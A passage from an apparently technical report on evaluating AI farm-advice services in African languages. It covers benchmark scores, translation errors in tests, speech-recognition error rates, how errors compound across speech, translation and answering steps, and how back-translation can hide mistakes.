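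| Benchmark | Languages | Subject | Question type | Origin | Scores harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IrokoBench | 17 African, incl. Hausa, Swahili | Maths, logic, general knowledge | Mostly multiple choice | Translated by people | No |
| AfroBench-Lite | 14 African, incl. Hausa, Swahili | Seven language, knowledge and maths tasks | Mixed | Existing datasets | No |
| Sahara | 517 African | Many language tasks | Mixed | Existing datasets | No |
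| Uhura | Six African, incl. Hausa, Swahili | Science, truthfulness | Mainly multiple choice | Translated by people | No |
| FLORES-200 | About 200, incl. Hausa, Swahili, Bambara, Gikuyu | General sentences | Translation | Translated by people | No |
| NaijaFacts | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Pidgin, English | National statistics | Short open answer | Written locally | No |
| Afri-MCQA | 15 African | Culture | Both | Written locally | No |
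| AfriGuard | Several African | Unsafe requests | Open | English scenarios set in African countries | Refusals only |
| AI AgriBench | English | US farming | Open | US advisory documents | No |
| AgReason | English | Farming | Open | AI drafts edited by experts | Counts contradictions |
| BhashaBench | Hindi, English | Farming and three other fields | Over 90% multiple choice | Indian exams | No |
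| KrishokChat | Bengali | Farming | Open | Bangladeshi government texts | Chemicals, doses, refusals |

The closest thing to a farming test in an African language is a dataset from Tanzania. *A Response-by-Retrieval Chatbot for Enhancing Horticulture Extension Services in Tanzania* describes this collection of 307 passages and 2,231 questions for a Swahili chatbot. It was built to run that one service, so there are no scores from it for comparing current models.

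*Benchmarking LLMs on African Livestock Knowledge Baseline* describes 420 questions that a Nigerian veterinary student drafted about local livestock. Misleading answers score zero. LLaMA 3.1 8B got 43% fully right and described the White Fulani, a cattle breed kept for both milk and meat, as a beef breed. The post doesn't say what language the questions were in. Digital Green has released 1.4 million questions from farmers in several languages, but the AI assistant FarmerChat generated the answers, so they can't serve as reference answers until agronomists check them.

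In *A Look at Benchmarking Initiatives*, Minkoff, Balasubramanian and colleagues write that there is still "no widely accepted way" to assess these tools. In *Beyond the model*, Kpodo and colleagues call current efforts fragmented because most belong to individual projects, each with its own data and criteria.

### What 2026 models score in each language

NaijaFacts has the most recent scores by language, given as percentages of correct answers. Each model answered the same 100 questions about Nigeria in five languages, from memory.

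| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| N-ATLaS (8B, adapted to Nigerian languages) | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |

GPT-5.6's eight-point lead over Claude Opus 5 in Hausa is weak grounds for choosing it. With 100 questions, a score near 28% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the order of the top three could be due to chance. The true margin is probably wider, because 81 of the Nigerian answers come from one survey report, and a model that has memorised it gains on many questions at once. Claude Opus 5 also marked all the answers, including its own. The 22-point gap between GPT-5.6 and Mistral Large 3 in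 Hausa is much safer to act on.

The low English scores show that language is only part of the problem. The eight models that Afolabi and colleagues tested averaged 20% in English on questions about Nigeria, and about 50% on the same questions about Britain and the United States. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language barely helped, because they lacked most of the facts about Nigeria.

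Farming services usually supply facts through RAG, so the British and American questions, where the models knew many of the answers, may be the more useful guide. The average score on these questions still fell from about 50% in English to 27% in Yoruba and, based on the published gaps, roughly 35% in Hausa. A farm service could see a similar drop even with good documents, although reading a fact from a passage is easier than remembering it.

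Tonja and colleagues found the opposite for everyday culture, where language was the larger obstacle. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the difference to subject matter, because the web has plenty about African culture but little about official statistics. In their English-only test covering all 54 African countries, the best model scored 96% on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. Nobody has run an equivalent test on crop pests, and a high score on culture doesn't imply a high score on pests.

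NaijaFacts leaves out Swahili and Bambara. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) includes one of the few direct comparisons of how well models write Bambara. Raters judged 82% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Bambara texts grammatical, but only 20% of GPT-4o's. In Hausa, GPT-4o did better, with 59% to Claude's 38%, so a team serving both Mali and northern Nigeria may need a different model for each. These models are out of date, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust any single "African languages" average.

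### How translation damages a test

Translating an English benchmark is much cheaper than writing a new one, but it can change the questions. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found a Slovenian maths problem in which the translation had changed feet to metres, so the expected answer no longer followed. In a Danish science question, the translation had changed a shorter stopping distance to a shorter stopping time. A model that reasons correctly from the translated question will be marked wrong.

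To estimate the damage, Thellmann and colleagues took questions that the translation service DeepL had put into European languages. They had four LLMs mark translation errors in 651 question-and-language pairs, then looked at whether eight other models answered correctly, which gave 4,993 results. A hard question may also be hard to translate, so a simple comparison of good and bad translations would mislead. The team therefore used a logistic regression:

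Probability of a correct answer = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains an error, S is 1 if the English original has a flaw, and E is 1 if the model got the English version right. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and σ converts the total into a probability. Accuracy was 6 to 8 percentage points lower when the translation contained an error, depending on which LLM marked the errors. Among questions the model had answered correctly in English, it was 6 to 11 points lower.

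GPT-5.2 marked 63% of the results as involving a faulty translation. Multiplying that share by the estimated drop of 6.76 points for those results gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points. In a separate check of 225 texts, GPT-5.2's marking matched that of professional translators most closely, but its F1 score for finding the same errors was only 0.55.

The ranking of the models hardly changed when the team estimated what they would have scored without the errors. A translated test can therefore help someone choose between models even if the scores themselves are wrong. This may not hold for Hausa or Bambara, because the study covered only European languages, where current models are all fairly strong. A garbled Bambara question could hurt some models much more than others. Thellmann and colleagues cite earlier work by Choenni and colleagues, who found that machine-translated tests may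 also overestimate what models can do, especially in low-resource languages.

Human translation helps, but it is harder to check in smaller languages. IrokoBench's coordinators corrected poor translations before paying for them, and the team then ran quality-estimation software on the results. Scores for Lingala, Twi and Wolof averaged about 0.5 out of 1, but the team concluded it could not rely on them because the software's underlying model had never been trained on those languages. For Ewe, Lingala and Wolof, the translators worked from French, so the general-knowledge questions were translated twice.

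The topic classification test SIB-200 and the reading test Belebele both reuse sentences from the translation benchmark FLORES, so one bad Hausa sentence can affect scores on all three. In 2024, researchers published corrections to FLORES for four African languages, including Hausa. Hausa translation scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of FLORES.

### Choosing a letter and writing advice

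Multiple-choice tests miss errors that a model can make in free text. Suppose a Hausa test question on how much urea a rice farmer should apply per hectare has four options: 60 kg, 100 kg, 200 kg and 300 kg. The model only has to pick the right figure, and the worst it can do is pick one of the other three. When a farmer asks the same question, the model answers in free text, so it can write 600 kg, give the wrong growth stage, or state the right quantity in a sentence that no Hausa speaker would understand. It can also leave out a safety instruction.

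Guessing also inflates the scores. On questions with four options, random guessing scores about 25%. If a model can answer some questions and guesses at random on the rest, the share it can answer is (score − 25%) ÷ 75%. Azime and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 averaged 60.2% on general knowledge in African languages on AfroBench-Lite. By this formula, it could answer about 47% of the questions without guessing.

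Uzor and colleagues gave models the same 59 questions about Igbo culture in two forms, multiple choice and written explanation. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but a native-speaking linguist rated only 2.3% of its explanations fully correct. The stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2% and 26.0%. Only one person marked the explanations, and explaining a custom is harder than recognising it, so the gap may not be the same size for farming advice. The figures combine English and Igbo prompts, but written answers were mostly wrong in English too, so the question format accounts for much of the gap. Shuffling the options significantly lowered the scores of four of the eight models.

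Scores in Hausa have a similar weakness. GPT-4o had the best average score on IrokoBench, yet *Synthetic Voice Data* reports that raters found about two in five of its Hausa texts ungrammatical. An evaluator could not have predicted these errors from the multiple-choice results, although awkward grammar will not always mislead a farmer.

### Ruling out weak models

Despite these faults, broad benchmarks can save an evaluator a good deal of money. Their scores are free, and an evaluator can use them to rule out weak models before paying native speakers for every reply they rate. Choosing from four options is easier than writing advice, so a model that cannot answer multiple-choice questions in Hausa is unlikely to write good advice in Hausa.

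English scores can't be used to judge how well a model works in African languages. On AfroBench-Lite, Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, averaged 80.6% in English, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 81.0%. In the African languages it averaged 43.5%, against 67.0% for GPT-4.1. Both models are now old, but the same comparison takes a few minutes for any newer pair with published results. Models built for African languages also need checking, since one of them, Lugha-Llama, averaged 21.0%.

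Before dropping a model, it is worth checking whether its score is believable. Azime and colleagues list a LLaMA 4 model at 97.6% for English maths but 11.2% for English general knowledge, far below what guessing would give. The most likely explanation is that the scoring software failed to read the model's answers, so a team that dropped it because of that score might lose a good model.

It also matters whether the service will use the model in the farmer's language at all. An English-pivot system translates Hausa questions into English before they reach the model. When Adelani and colleagues machine-translated IrokoBench's questions into English, the average score of Gemma 2 27B, which was weak in African languages, rose from 37.1% to 48.0%, while that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was already strong, fell from 58.3% to 49.1%. A low Hausa score is therefore a reason to reject a model for direct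 use in Hausa, but the model may still do well enough with translated questions.

Once two or three models are left, published scores are little help in choosing among them, and the team needs to test them on farming questions in the farmer's language. Translating a small set need not be expensive. Adelani and colleagues paid $355.86 in Nigeria to have 1,020 sentence-pair items translated, or about 35 cents each. Farm questions with full reference answers are longer and more technical, and an agronomist who speaks Hausa would have to check the chemical names. Even at twenty times that rate, translating 200 of them would cost about $1,400.

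## Testing the speech and translation steps separately

Translated test questions can show how well a model writes in Hausa, but most farmers will speak their questions into a phone. The model then answers whatever text the speech recognition and translation software produce. A Hindi speaker might ask about *davā* (medicine or pesticide), and the software might write *dāvā* (a claim). The model could give a fluent and accurate answer about crop insurance claims. An evaluator who compares the English answer with the English question will find nothing wrong, because both are about claims.

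*Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Digital Green's engineers found 335 cases of that substitution in farmers' recordings. To catch such errors, someone who speaks English and the farmer's language has to listen to the recording and write down in English what the farmer asked. The evaluator can then compare that with the English question the software produced, without reading the farmer's language.

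### Finding the step that failed

If the two English questions differ, the team needs to know which step to fix. It can run the same question three times, each time having a person do more of the software's work.

| Starting point | Steps that can still spoil the English answer |
|---|---|
| The farmer's recording | Speech recognition, translation, answering |
| A native speaker's transcript | Translation, answering |
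| A bilingual person's English translation | Answering |

If the system answers correctly from the transcript but incorrectly from the recording, the error comes from speech recognition. This happened in the Hindi mushroom case, where the software wrote *machchharon* ("mosquitoes") and then translated that word correctly.

The paddy error came from translation. Collis and colleagues traced it to variant spellings such as *dhaan* and *dhan*. Models from Google and Bhashini, India's public language service, mistranslated some of these spellings. A farmer could therefore get an answer about money even if the speech recogniser transcribed the question perfectly. The team should run the transcript through the translation step with each common spelling.

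If a model goes straight from speech to an answer, the team can't measure the steps in between, but it can still compare the model's answer to the recording with its answer to the same question typed out.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of speech recognition is word error rate (WER). A person transcribes the recording, and software compares the automatic transcript with that reference:

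WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of words the software replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose a farmer asks "when should I plant beans on this field" and the transcript reads "when should I plant beams this field". One of the eight words is wrong and another is missing, so the WER is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 8, or 25%.

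WER can exceed 100% because the software can add any number of words. If a farmer says three words and the software writes five wrong ones, it has replaced three and added two, so the WER is 5 ÷ 3, or 167%. Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues note in *WaxalNet* (2026) that this happens when a model gets stuck in a loop and inserts many words. In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR)* (2026), a test of Ghanaian languages, Google's Gemma 3n had a WER of 337% on Bible recordings in Twi.

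A more serious weakness is that every word counts the same. Losing "on" does no harm, but changing "beans" to "beams" removes the crop from the question. Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues list the substitutions they saw most often in Hindi, including these:

| The farmer said | The software wrote | Times seen |
|---|---|---|
| *davā*, medicine or pesticide | *dāvā*, claim | 335 |
| *khād*, fertilizer | *khādya*, food | 194 |
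| *bīj*, seed | *bīch*, in between | 153 |
| *ropne*, to transplant | *rokne*, to stop | 88 |

To reflect this, *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) gives each word a weight. Words for crops, pests and farming practices weigh 4; soil, weather and timing, 3; quantities and places, 2; and everything else, 1. The weighted error rate is the total weight of the errors divided by the total weight of the reference. If "plant" and "beans" weigh 4 each and the other six words weigh 1 each, the reference weighs 14. Leaving out "on" gives a weighted rate of 1 ÷ 14, or 7%, while leaving out "beans" gives 4 ÷ 14, or 29%. The ordinary WER is 12.5% in both cases.

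The weights changed which software ranked first. On farmers' questions in Hindi, Google's speech-to-text service had the lowest WER, 16.2%, but came fifth on the weighted rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro came third on WER and first on the weighted rate. But the team set the weights by its own judgement, and a weight of 2 seems low for quantities in a service that gives out pesticide doses.

WER also allows only one correct spelling for each word. In Bambara, the word for sovereignty can be written as *yɛrɛmahɔrɔnya* or, with a space, as *yɛrɛma hɔrɔnya*. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (Diallo, Diarra and colleagues, 2026) gives a five-word sentence in which that space alone counts as two errors, one replaced word and one added word. This makes the WER 40%, although a listener would hear no difference. Writers can also shorten *bɛ a* to *b'a*, and the scoring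 software treats the two as different.

Developers reduce this problem by normalising both texts, which means converting them to the same conventions before comparing them. For example, Olufemi and colleagues remove apostrophes and replace hyphens with spaces. Character error rate (CER), which applies the same formula to letters, also penalises small differences less, and the sovereignty sentence scores 2.8%. But CER can penalise serious errors too little, since the Hindi words for fertilizer and food differ by only a few letters.

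### Bambara: one model, three scores

Diallo and colleagues tested 37 models on an hour of spoken Bambara. The lowest word error rate (WER) was 46.76%, so even the best model got nearly half the words wrong by this measure. All five versions of OpenAI's Whisper, which OpenAI had not trained on Bambara, scored between 107% and 123%. One turned a sentence into a row of sixes, and others wrote in Arabic script. The lowest character error rate (CER) was 13.00%, from a different model than the one with the lowest WER. This suggests that many of the word errors were small or involved word boundaries.

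The recording was far easier to transcribe than a farmer's phone call, because one man read a translation of Mali's constitution in a studio, with no French mixed in. But the constitutional terms made the vocabulary harder. Farmers rarely use them, so a model could do better on farm questions than it did here.

WER varies considerably with the type of speech. For *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP*, Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues (2025) recorded 612 hours of unscripted Bambara from 512 people in southern Mali, with farming among the topics. They trained a small model on 98 hours of it. Its WER was about 29% on other recordings from the same collection and 36% to 38% on a noisier set that included street interviews and radio. Diallo and colleagues measured 49% on the constitution. If a supplier quotes a WER for Bambara, the evaluator should ask who was speaking, about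 what, and where.

On the noisier set, native speakers slightly preferred the transcripts from a model with a WER of 39.44% to those from the newer model, even though the newer model's WER was lower, at 36.07%. RobotsMali had trained the preferred model on everyday speech, which it describes in *Kunnafonidilaw ka Cadeau* (2025). Many other speech collections try to exclude background noise, slang and switching between languages.

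The 612-hour collection is one of those. Its field staff encouraged people to avoid French, and transcribers replaced French words, including numbers, with a tag. When a farmer gives a dose in French, a model trained on these transcripts may write the tag instead and leave out the figure the evaluator most needs.

### Hausa: good scores on read sentences

Published Hausa scores are better, but most come from recordings of people reading aloud. *Sometin Beta Pass Notin* (Ogun, 2026) reports a WER of 24.38% on FLEURS, a standard set of read sentences. No published test appears to cover Hausa farming questions, so the closest substitute is a medical one.

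In *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR*, Ankeli, Luqman and colleagues (2026) had ten people from six northern Nigerian states read 25 health sentences into their own phones in quiet rooms. Meta's MMS model had a word error rate (WER) of 29.56% on these recordings. Adding a small statistical model of which Hausa words tend to follow each other cut this to 23.33%.

Errors were much more common in the words that mattered most. MMS missed 48% of the terms for medicines and treatments, and still missed 31% with the added model. It missed 57% of the terms for parts of the body, and the added model did not help. Pesticide names may be just as hard, and a WER in the twenties would not reveal it.

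Results are less encouraging for less tidy speech. Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026), in *From Speech to Text Corpora*, used a Nigerian government model to transcribe Hausa YouTube videos and asked native speakers to rate 50 transcribed segments from 0 to 100. The average rating was 57.4, and 60% of the segments were acceptable. Some of the videos were music, which is harder to transcribe than a phone call.

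The same team's model for Fongbe, a tonal language of Benin, had a WER of only 9.48% on read speech, but its YouTube transcripts averaged 36.5 out of 100. Its average confidence score was 0.84, higher than the Hausa model's 0.73. An evaluator therefore can't rely on the software's confidence scores to find bad transcripts, particularly in a tonal language such as Bambara.

### Gikuyu: good recognition, poor translation

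The Gikuyu work in Kenya shows why testing each step separately is not enough. Digital Green and two technology partners, Karya and Gooey.ai, collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and validated 76 of them. They used the data to fine-tune the speech model MMS, and Collis and colleagues describe the result as the best Gikuyu speech recogniser available at the time.

The teams then passed its transcripts to translation software and had an LLM score how much of the meaning was preserved in the English text. A score of 1 meant perfect meaning and grammar, 0.4 meant some meaning survived, and 0 meant nonsense. The combined results were much worse than those for recognition alone.

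Collis and colleagues suspect the cause is diacritics, the marks above letters. Gikuyu puts a tilde on some *i*s and *u*s, as in the name Gĩkũyũ, but the spelling isn't standardized and some writers use a different mark. The speech models followed different conventions, and some added extra marks. Gikuyu speakers can still tell what is meant, but the translation software produced substantially different English depending on the marks.

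The team did not establish that this was the cause. A simple test would be to take correct transcripts, change only the marks, translate both versions and compare the English. If the English changes, the developer can convert every transcript to the convention that translates best. The way the developer calculates WER also matters, because if the scoring software strips out the marks first, a recogniser can get an excellent score for text that the translation software can't use.

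Newer speech models are available, such as Microsoft's *Paza*, which covers six Kenyan languages, including Gikuyu. Its developers tested it with farmers on everyday phones. Microsoft Research's *PazaBench Leaderboard* scores 53 models across 61 African languages. A better speech model would still need to produce text that the translation software can read.

### How errors multiply

Suppose the meaning survives speech recognition for 85% of questions, translation into English for 90%, answering for 92% and translation back for 90%. These figures are invented, but the first is close to what Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues found in India, where an LLM judged that the farmer's point fully survived transcription in 83% of recordings with little noise and 78% of very noisy ones. If each step fails independently of the others, the share of questions that come through all four is:

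0.85 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 0.63

About 37% of farmers would get a reply affected by an error in at least one step, although no single step fails more than 15% of the time. An evaluator who tests only the English answers would find that 92% are correct. If the model answered every English question correctly, the share of farmers who get an error-free reply would rise from about 63% to only 69%. Improving speech recognition from 85% to 95% would raise it to 71%.

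Multiplying the rates is correct only if failures at different steps are independent, and often they aren't. An unusual dialect word, for example, can cause errors in both speech recognition and translation. When failures fall on the same questions, more questions come through intact than multiplying predicts. With these four rates, 85% would come through intact if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and 57% if no two ever affected the same question.

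The total could be lower still if the team measured translation on neatly typed text but the software has to translate rough transcripts. It could also be higher, because an LLM may work out from the rest of the question that "beams" should be "beans". So the team also has to test the whole chain. If the result is well below the product of the separate rates, the likely cause is a mismatch between two steps, as in Gikuyu.

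Improving one step may not improve the final answer. In a small pilot, Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues cleaned up very noisy recordings and got better transcripts, but an LLM judge did not prefer the resulting answers. On the hardest recordings, the transcripts made with and without the cleanup were both wrong, in different ways.

### Recording farmers' questions

The main test needs recordings of real questions, made on the phones farmers use and in the places they call from. The recordings should cover several dialects and include second-language speakers, since many callers to a Hausa service in Borno would be second-language speakers. The range of accents in the 612-hour Bambara collection was deliberately limited, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well a system would understand callers from northern Mali.

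Some test recordings should include voices other than the farmer's. About one in five of the Indian recordings had more than one speaker, often because a relative or extension worker was helping the farmer use the app. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a word error rate of 82.5% on these recordings, which fell to 47.6% when software first picked out the farmer's voice.

With 200 recordings and a success rate of 85%, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. For a dialect with only 40 recordings it is about 11 points, so the test can show that the service handles the dialect very badly but cannot detect a modest gap. These margins assume 200 different questions. Ankeli and colleagues had 250 recordings but only 25 different sentences, and their estimate of 29.56% could plausibly have been from 25% to 35%.

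Transcribing the recordings takes much longer than playing them. Diarra and colleagues' staff needed about 17 hours of work for each hour of Bambara, even when correcting automatic drafts, and an earlier project needed 36. At those rates, two hundred 15-second questions, or 50 minutes of audio, would take between 14 and 30 hours. A team with less money could skip the transcripts and have a bilingual person write only the English meaning. The team could then find questions that came out wrong in English, but not tell whether speech recognition or translation caused the error.

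### Crop names, products and numbers

Random questions may contain few pesticide names, so the team should test these separately. It can start from the local product names collected for the red lines, add crops and pests, and have several people record each name in a full sentence. Ankeli and colleagues' method gives a simple score:

Term error rate = listed terms missing from the transcript ÷ listed terms spoken

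This score ignores terms that the software adds, so a transcript could include a pesticide the speaker never mentioned and still get a perfect result. The evaluator should count added terms too. The list should also include pairs of words that sound alike, such as the Hindi words for "seed" and "in between". A spelling checker won't catch a mix-up between them because both are real words. The team should then run the same sentences through the translation step and check that each term appears in the English translation.

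Numbers need separate recordings. Ogun notes that Nigerians usually say dates and measurements in English even when speaking another language, so the team should record each quantity once in Hausa and once in English. In Mali, the second language would be French. Units matter as much as figures, and Chandrashekar and colleagues found software writing *ekad* ("acre") as *ek* ("one"). Before scoring, the team has to convert "5" and "five" to the same form, or correct numbers will count as errors.

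An English-speaking evaluator can check the English text against the script and should pass a dose question only if the number, unit, product and crop are all correct. Even if all 100 dose questions pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

### Reading the question back

Once the service is running, only the farmer knows what the question was. The service can repeat its version of the question before answering: "You want to know when to plant beans in Embu. Is that right?" Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues propose asking farmers to confirm doubtful words that matter, such as a chemical or a dose, but they have not tested the idea.

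The service should translate the English question back into the farmer's language and read that version to the farmer. If it reads out its transcript instead, the farmer can catch a recognition error but not a translation error. In the paddy case, the farmer would hear the right word and say yes, while the model answered a question about money. Translating back can introduce new errors, but a farmer who hears a garbled question can at least say no.

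A farmer may also say yes out of politeness or impatience. To measure this, the team can deliberately read back some wrong questions to volunteers and count how many they reject. If the software gets 15% of questions wrong and farmers catch 80% of those, 3% of all questions will still go ahead with the wrong meaning.

Each read-back adds several seconds to the call, so developers will want to limit read-backs to questions about chemicals and doses. But if the software has already turned "pesticide" into "claim", it won't recognise the question as one about chemicals and won't ask the farmer to confirm it. Reading back every question is safer during a trial.

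## Reading the answers through machine translation

Suppose the service has understood the question and written a reply in Hausa. An evaluator who reads no Hausa will probably paste the reply into a translation program and judge the English. This method, called back-translation, costs almost nothing. With an English-pivot system, the evaluator can compare the back-translation with the English draft. If the model wrote directly in Hausa, there is no draft, so the evaluator has to use a reference answer instead.

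An evaluator who reads the answers through machine translation is judging both the AI that wrote them and the translator. If the English reads badly, the Hausa may be bad, or the translator may have mistranslated good Hausa. The translator may also turn bad Hausa into English that reads well.

### Four possible outcomes

In an invented example, 60 of 1,000 Hausa answers are wrong. Machine translation into English makes 30% of the wrong answers read as right and 5% of the right answers read as wrong. The example assumes that the evaluator never misjudges the English.

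| Hausa answer | English translation | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Reads as right | The correct dose comes through intact | 893 |
| Right | Reads as wrong | The translator drops "not" from a warning | 47 |
| Wrong | Reads as right | The Hausa makes gloves optional, but the English says "must" | 18 |
| Wrong | Reads as wrong | A tenfold overdose comes through intact | 42 |

The evaluator flags 89 answers, of which only 42 are wrong, and misses 18 wrong ones. The check is still useful, because about 2% of the answers that pass are wrong, compared with 6% of all answers. But the evaluator would report an error rate of 8.9%, about 50% higher than the true rate.

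Comparisons between services also become less accurate. A second service with 30 wrong answers, half as many as the first, would get about 70 flags, so it would appear to make only about a fifth fewer errors.

If the evaluator knows how often translation misleads, a formula can correct the total:

True error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − hidden rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.089 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.05), or 6%. The result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. With the same 89 flags, a false alarm rate of 7% would give a true error rate of 3.0%, and a false alarm rate of 3% would give 8.8%. To measure a false alarm rate of 5% to within two percentage points, the evaluator would need to translate about 450 answers that native speakers had already approved. To measure the hidden rate, a native speaker would plant errors in good answers and the evaluator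 would count how many are still visible in English.

A single hidden rate also doesn't show which kinds of error translation hides. Clear but bad advice, such as an instruction to spray fomesafen on sesame, should usually still be recognizable after translation. Translation is more likely to repair garbled or badly worded advice. If 40 of the 60 wrong answers contain bad farming advice and translation hides 10% of them, while the other 20 contain language errors and translation hides 70% of them, the evaluator misses 4 of the first kind and 14 of the second. The total is still 18, but most of these are errors that a Hausa speaker would have noticed at once.

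### How a fluent translator hides a mistake

A translation model produces English that is likely given the source text. When the source is garbled, the most likely English is often what a sensible writer would have meant. For example, if a Hausa answer reads word for word as "gloves wear may medicine spray", the model may well return "You must wear gloves when spraying pesticide". The evaluator would then see a good safety instruction instead of the garbled text the farmer received.

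Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, measured this effect using farm machinery manuals that one manufacturer publishes in many languages. The study planted a single error in each test passage. One kind of error changed a service interval from 30 hours to 300. Others changed "switch off" to "switch on", removed a "not", or weakened "must" to "should" or "may". A small language model then translated the passages back into English, both before and after it was trained on ten of the manufacturer's other manuals.

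The trained version hid many errors that the untrained version had left visible, most often weakened obligations, while its scores for translation quality rose. This is probably because 69% and 42% of the passages in the two test manuals also appeared word for word in the training manuals, so the model had already been trained on the correct English sentences and tended to reproduce them.

The experiment used European languages, planted errors and a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so we cannot use it to estimate the hidden rate for Hausa. But it suggests a risk for farm services. A developer may train a translation model on the same advice documents that the chatbot uses, which could improve the Hausa that farmers receive. If an evaluator then uses that model to check the chatbot's answers, the translation may give the documents' advice even where the Hausa answer differs from it.

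Using the same model to write and translate the answers carries a similar risk. Suppose a model has learned to use the Hausa word for weedkiller when it means insecticide. When it translates its answer into English, it makes the same mistake in reverse, so the evaluator reads "insecticide" and misses the error, while a farmer following the Hausa answer would spray weedkiller.

When a model translates its own output back into English, it can hide its mistakes, even in a fresh conversation. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark covering 29 languages, has a model translate 100 English sentences into another language and then translate them back in a separate request. The model can't copy the original sentences, but if it wrongly pairs an English word with a foreign one, it can repeat the mistake in reverse and return the original English word. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that the result mixes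 the quality of the two directions.

### What translation adds of its own

Evidence on Hausa translation is growing, but much of it covers translation into Hausa, while evaluators need translation from Hausa into English. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) tested LLMs on translating English sentences into Hausa and Fongbe, a tonal language of Benin. Three raters per language scored 50 sentences from each of three models on a scale from 1 to 5.

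| Model | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.46 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.19 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.37 | 2.20 |

These models are now more than a year old, and the gap between the top two in Hausa is small for a test of 50 sentences. The gap between the languages is large, with two of the models scoring close to the lowest possible score in Fongbe. The team did not test Bambara, and the Hausa scores don't show how well the models translate into it.

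In *AfriScience-MT*, Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in both directions. Science writers summarised 230 research papers in plain English, and professional translators put the summaries into six African languages, including Hausa. The team scored the models with SSA-COMET, an automatic measure trained on human ratings of translations into African languages. On single sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 69.1 from Hausa into English and 64.8 from English into Hausa. It also scored higher into English than out of it for Amharic and Zulu, but lower for Luganda, Northern Sotho and Yoruba. The Hausa result is encouraging for back-translation, but an evaluator can't assume the same for another language.

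Those scores are not percentages of correct sentences. The Hausa in the test also came from professionals, but an evaluator has to translate Hausa that a machine wrote. A model that is excellent at reading good Hausa can still correct the mistakes in bad Hausa as it translates, and this test would not detect that.

In the same study, two LLM judges also marked errors in longer texts that four commercial models had translated, in both directions. Wrong translations made up 77–80% of the accuracy errors, omissions 13–17% and invented additions 5–7%. Abdulmumin and colleagues say the most common mistake was replacing a specialised term with a generic or incorrect one. If a translator turns the name of a particular herbicide into "weedkiller", the evaluator can no longer tell whether the product suits the crop. No bilingual experts checked these error counts, and only 67 of the 970 test sentences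 were about agriculture.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three LLMs translate technical Ancient Greek into English. Each model translated ten passages from each of two works by the physician Galen, one explaining medical theory and the other containing drug recipes, and experts checked every line. They found 5 critical errors in the 30 translations of the theory and 57 in the 30 translations of the recipes. Three recipe passages accounted for 49 of those 57 errors, and the rarity of the technical terms was the strongest predictor of failure.

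Farm answers about pesticides resemble the recipes more than the theory because they combine uncommon names with amounts and instructions, and a mistake can cause harm. The pass rate for the recipe translations also depended on the scoring method, falling from 63% when the experts graded by total penalty points to 43% when they failed any translation with a critical error.

### Scores for translation quality

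Developers often support their choice of translator with an automatic score. Many of these scores compare the output with a human translation. BLEU counts the runs of words the two share, and chrF counts shared runs of letters. Both can give a correct translation a low score. The Hausa for "book" is *littafi* and the plural is *littattafai*, so a small grammatical change alters much of the word. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra point out that a correct translation with a different valid plural would lose marks.

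Newer measures try to compare meaning. BERTScore converts words into vectors and checks how close they are, but its underlying model gave different Hausa texts an average similarity of 0.995 out of 1, so a bad translation would look nearly as close to the reference as a good one. Another measure, COMET, gave its highest Fongbe score to Qwen2.5-7B, which came last on BLEU and chrF and was so weak that the team left it out of the human ratings.

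For Hausa, all five measures ranked Claude Sonnet 4 first, while the human raters preferred GPT-4o Mini. Neither ranking is final. The same study found that automatic rankings became stable only at about 2,500 sentences. Gemini appeared to lead in Hausa with 1,000 sentences but was third with 10,000. Some of the reference translations were also poor, and one sentence labeled as Fongbe was actually Chinese written in Latin letters.

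A farm answer has no human translation to compare with, so the evaluator needs quality estimation, which scores a translation using only the source text and the translation itself. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested quality estimation on news sentences that machines had translated into African languages, mostly from English. An English-pivot system also translates in this direction when it turns its English draft into the farmer's language. The team compared the automatic scores with those of bilingual native speakers, using a rank correlation in which 1 means that both sets of scores put the translations in the same order.

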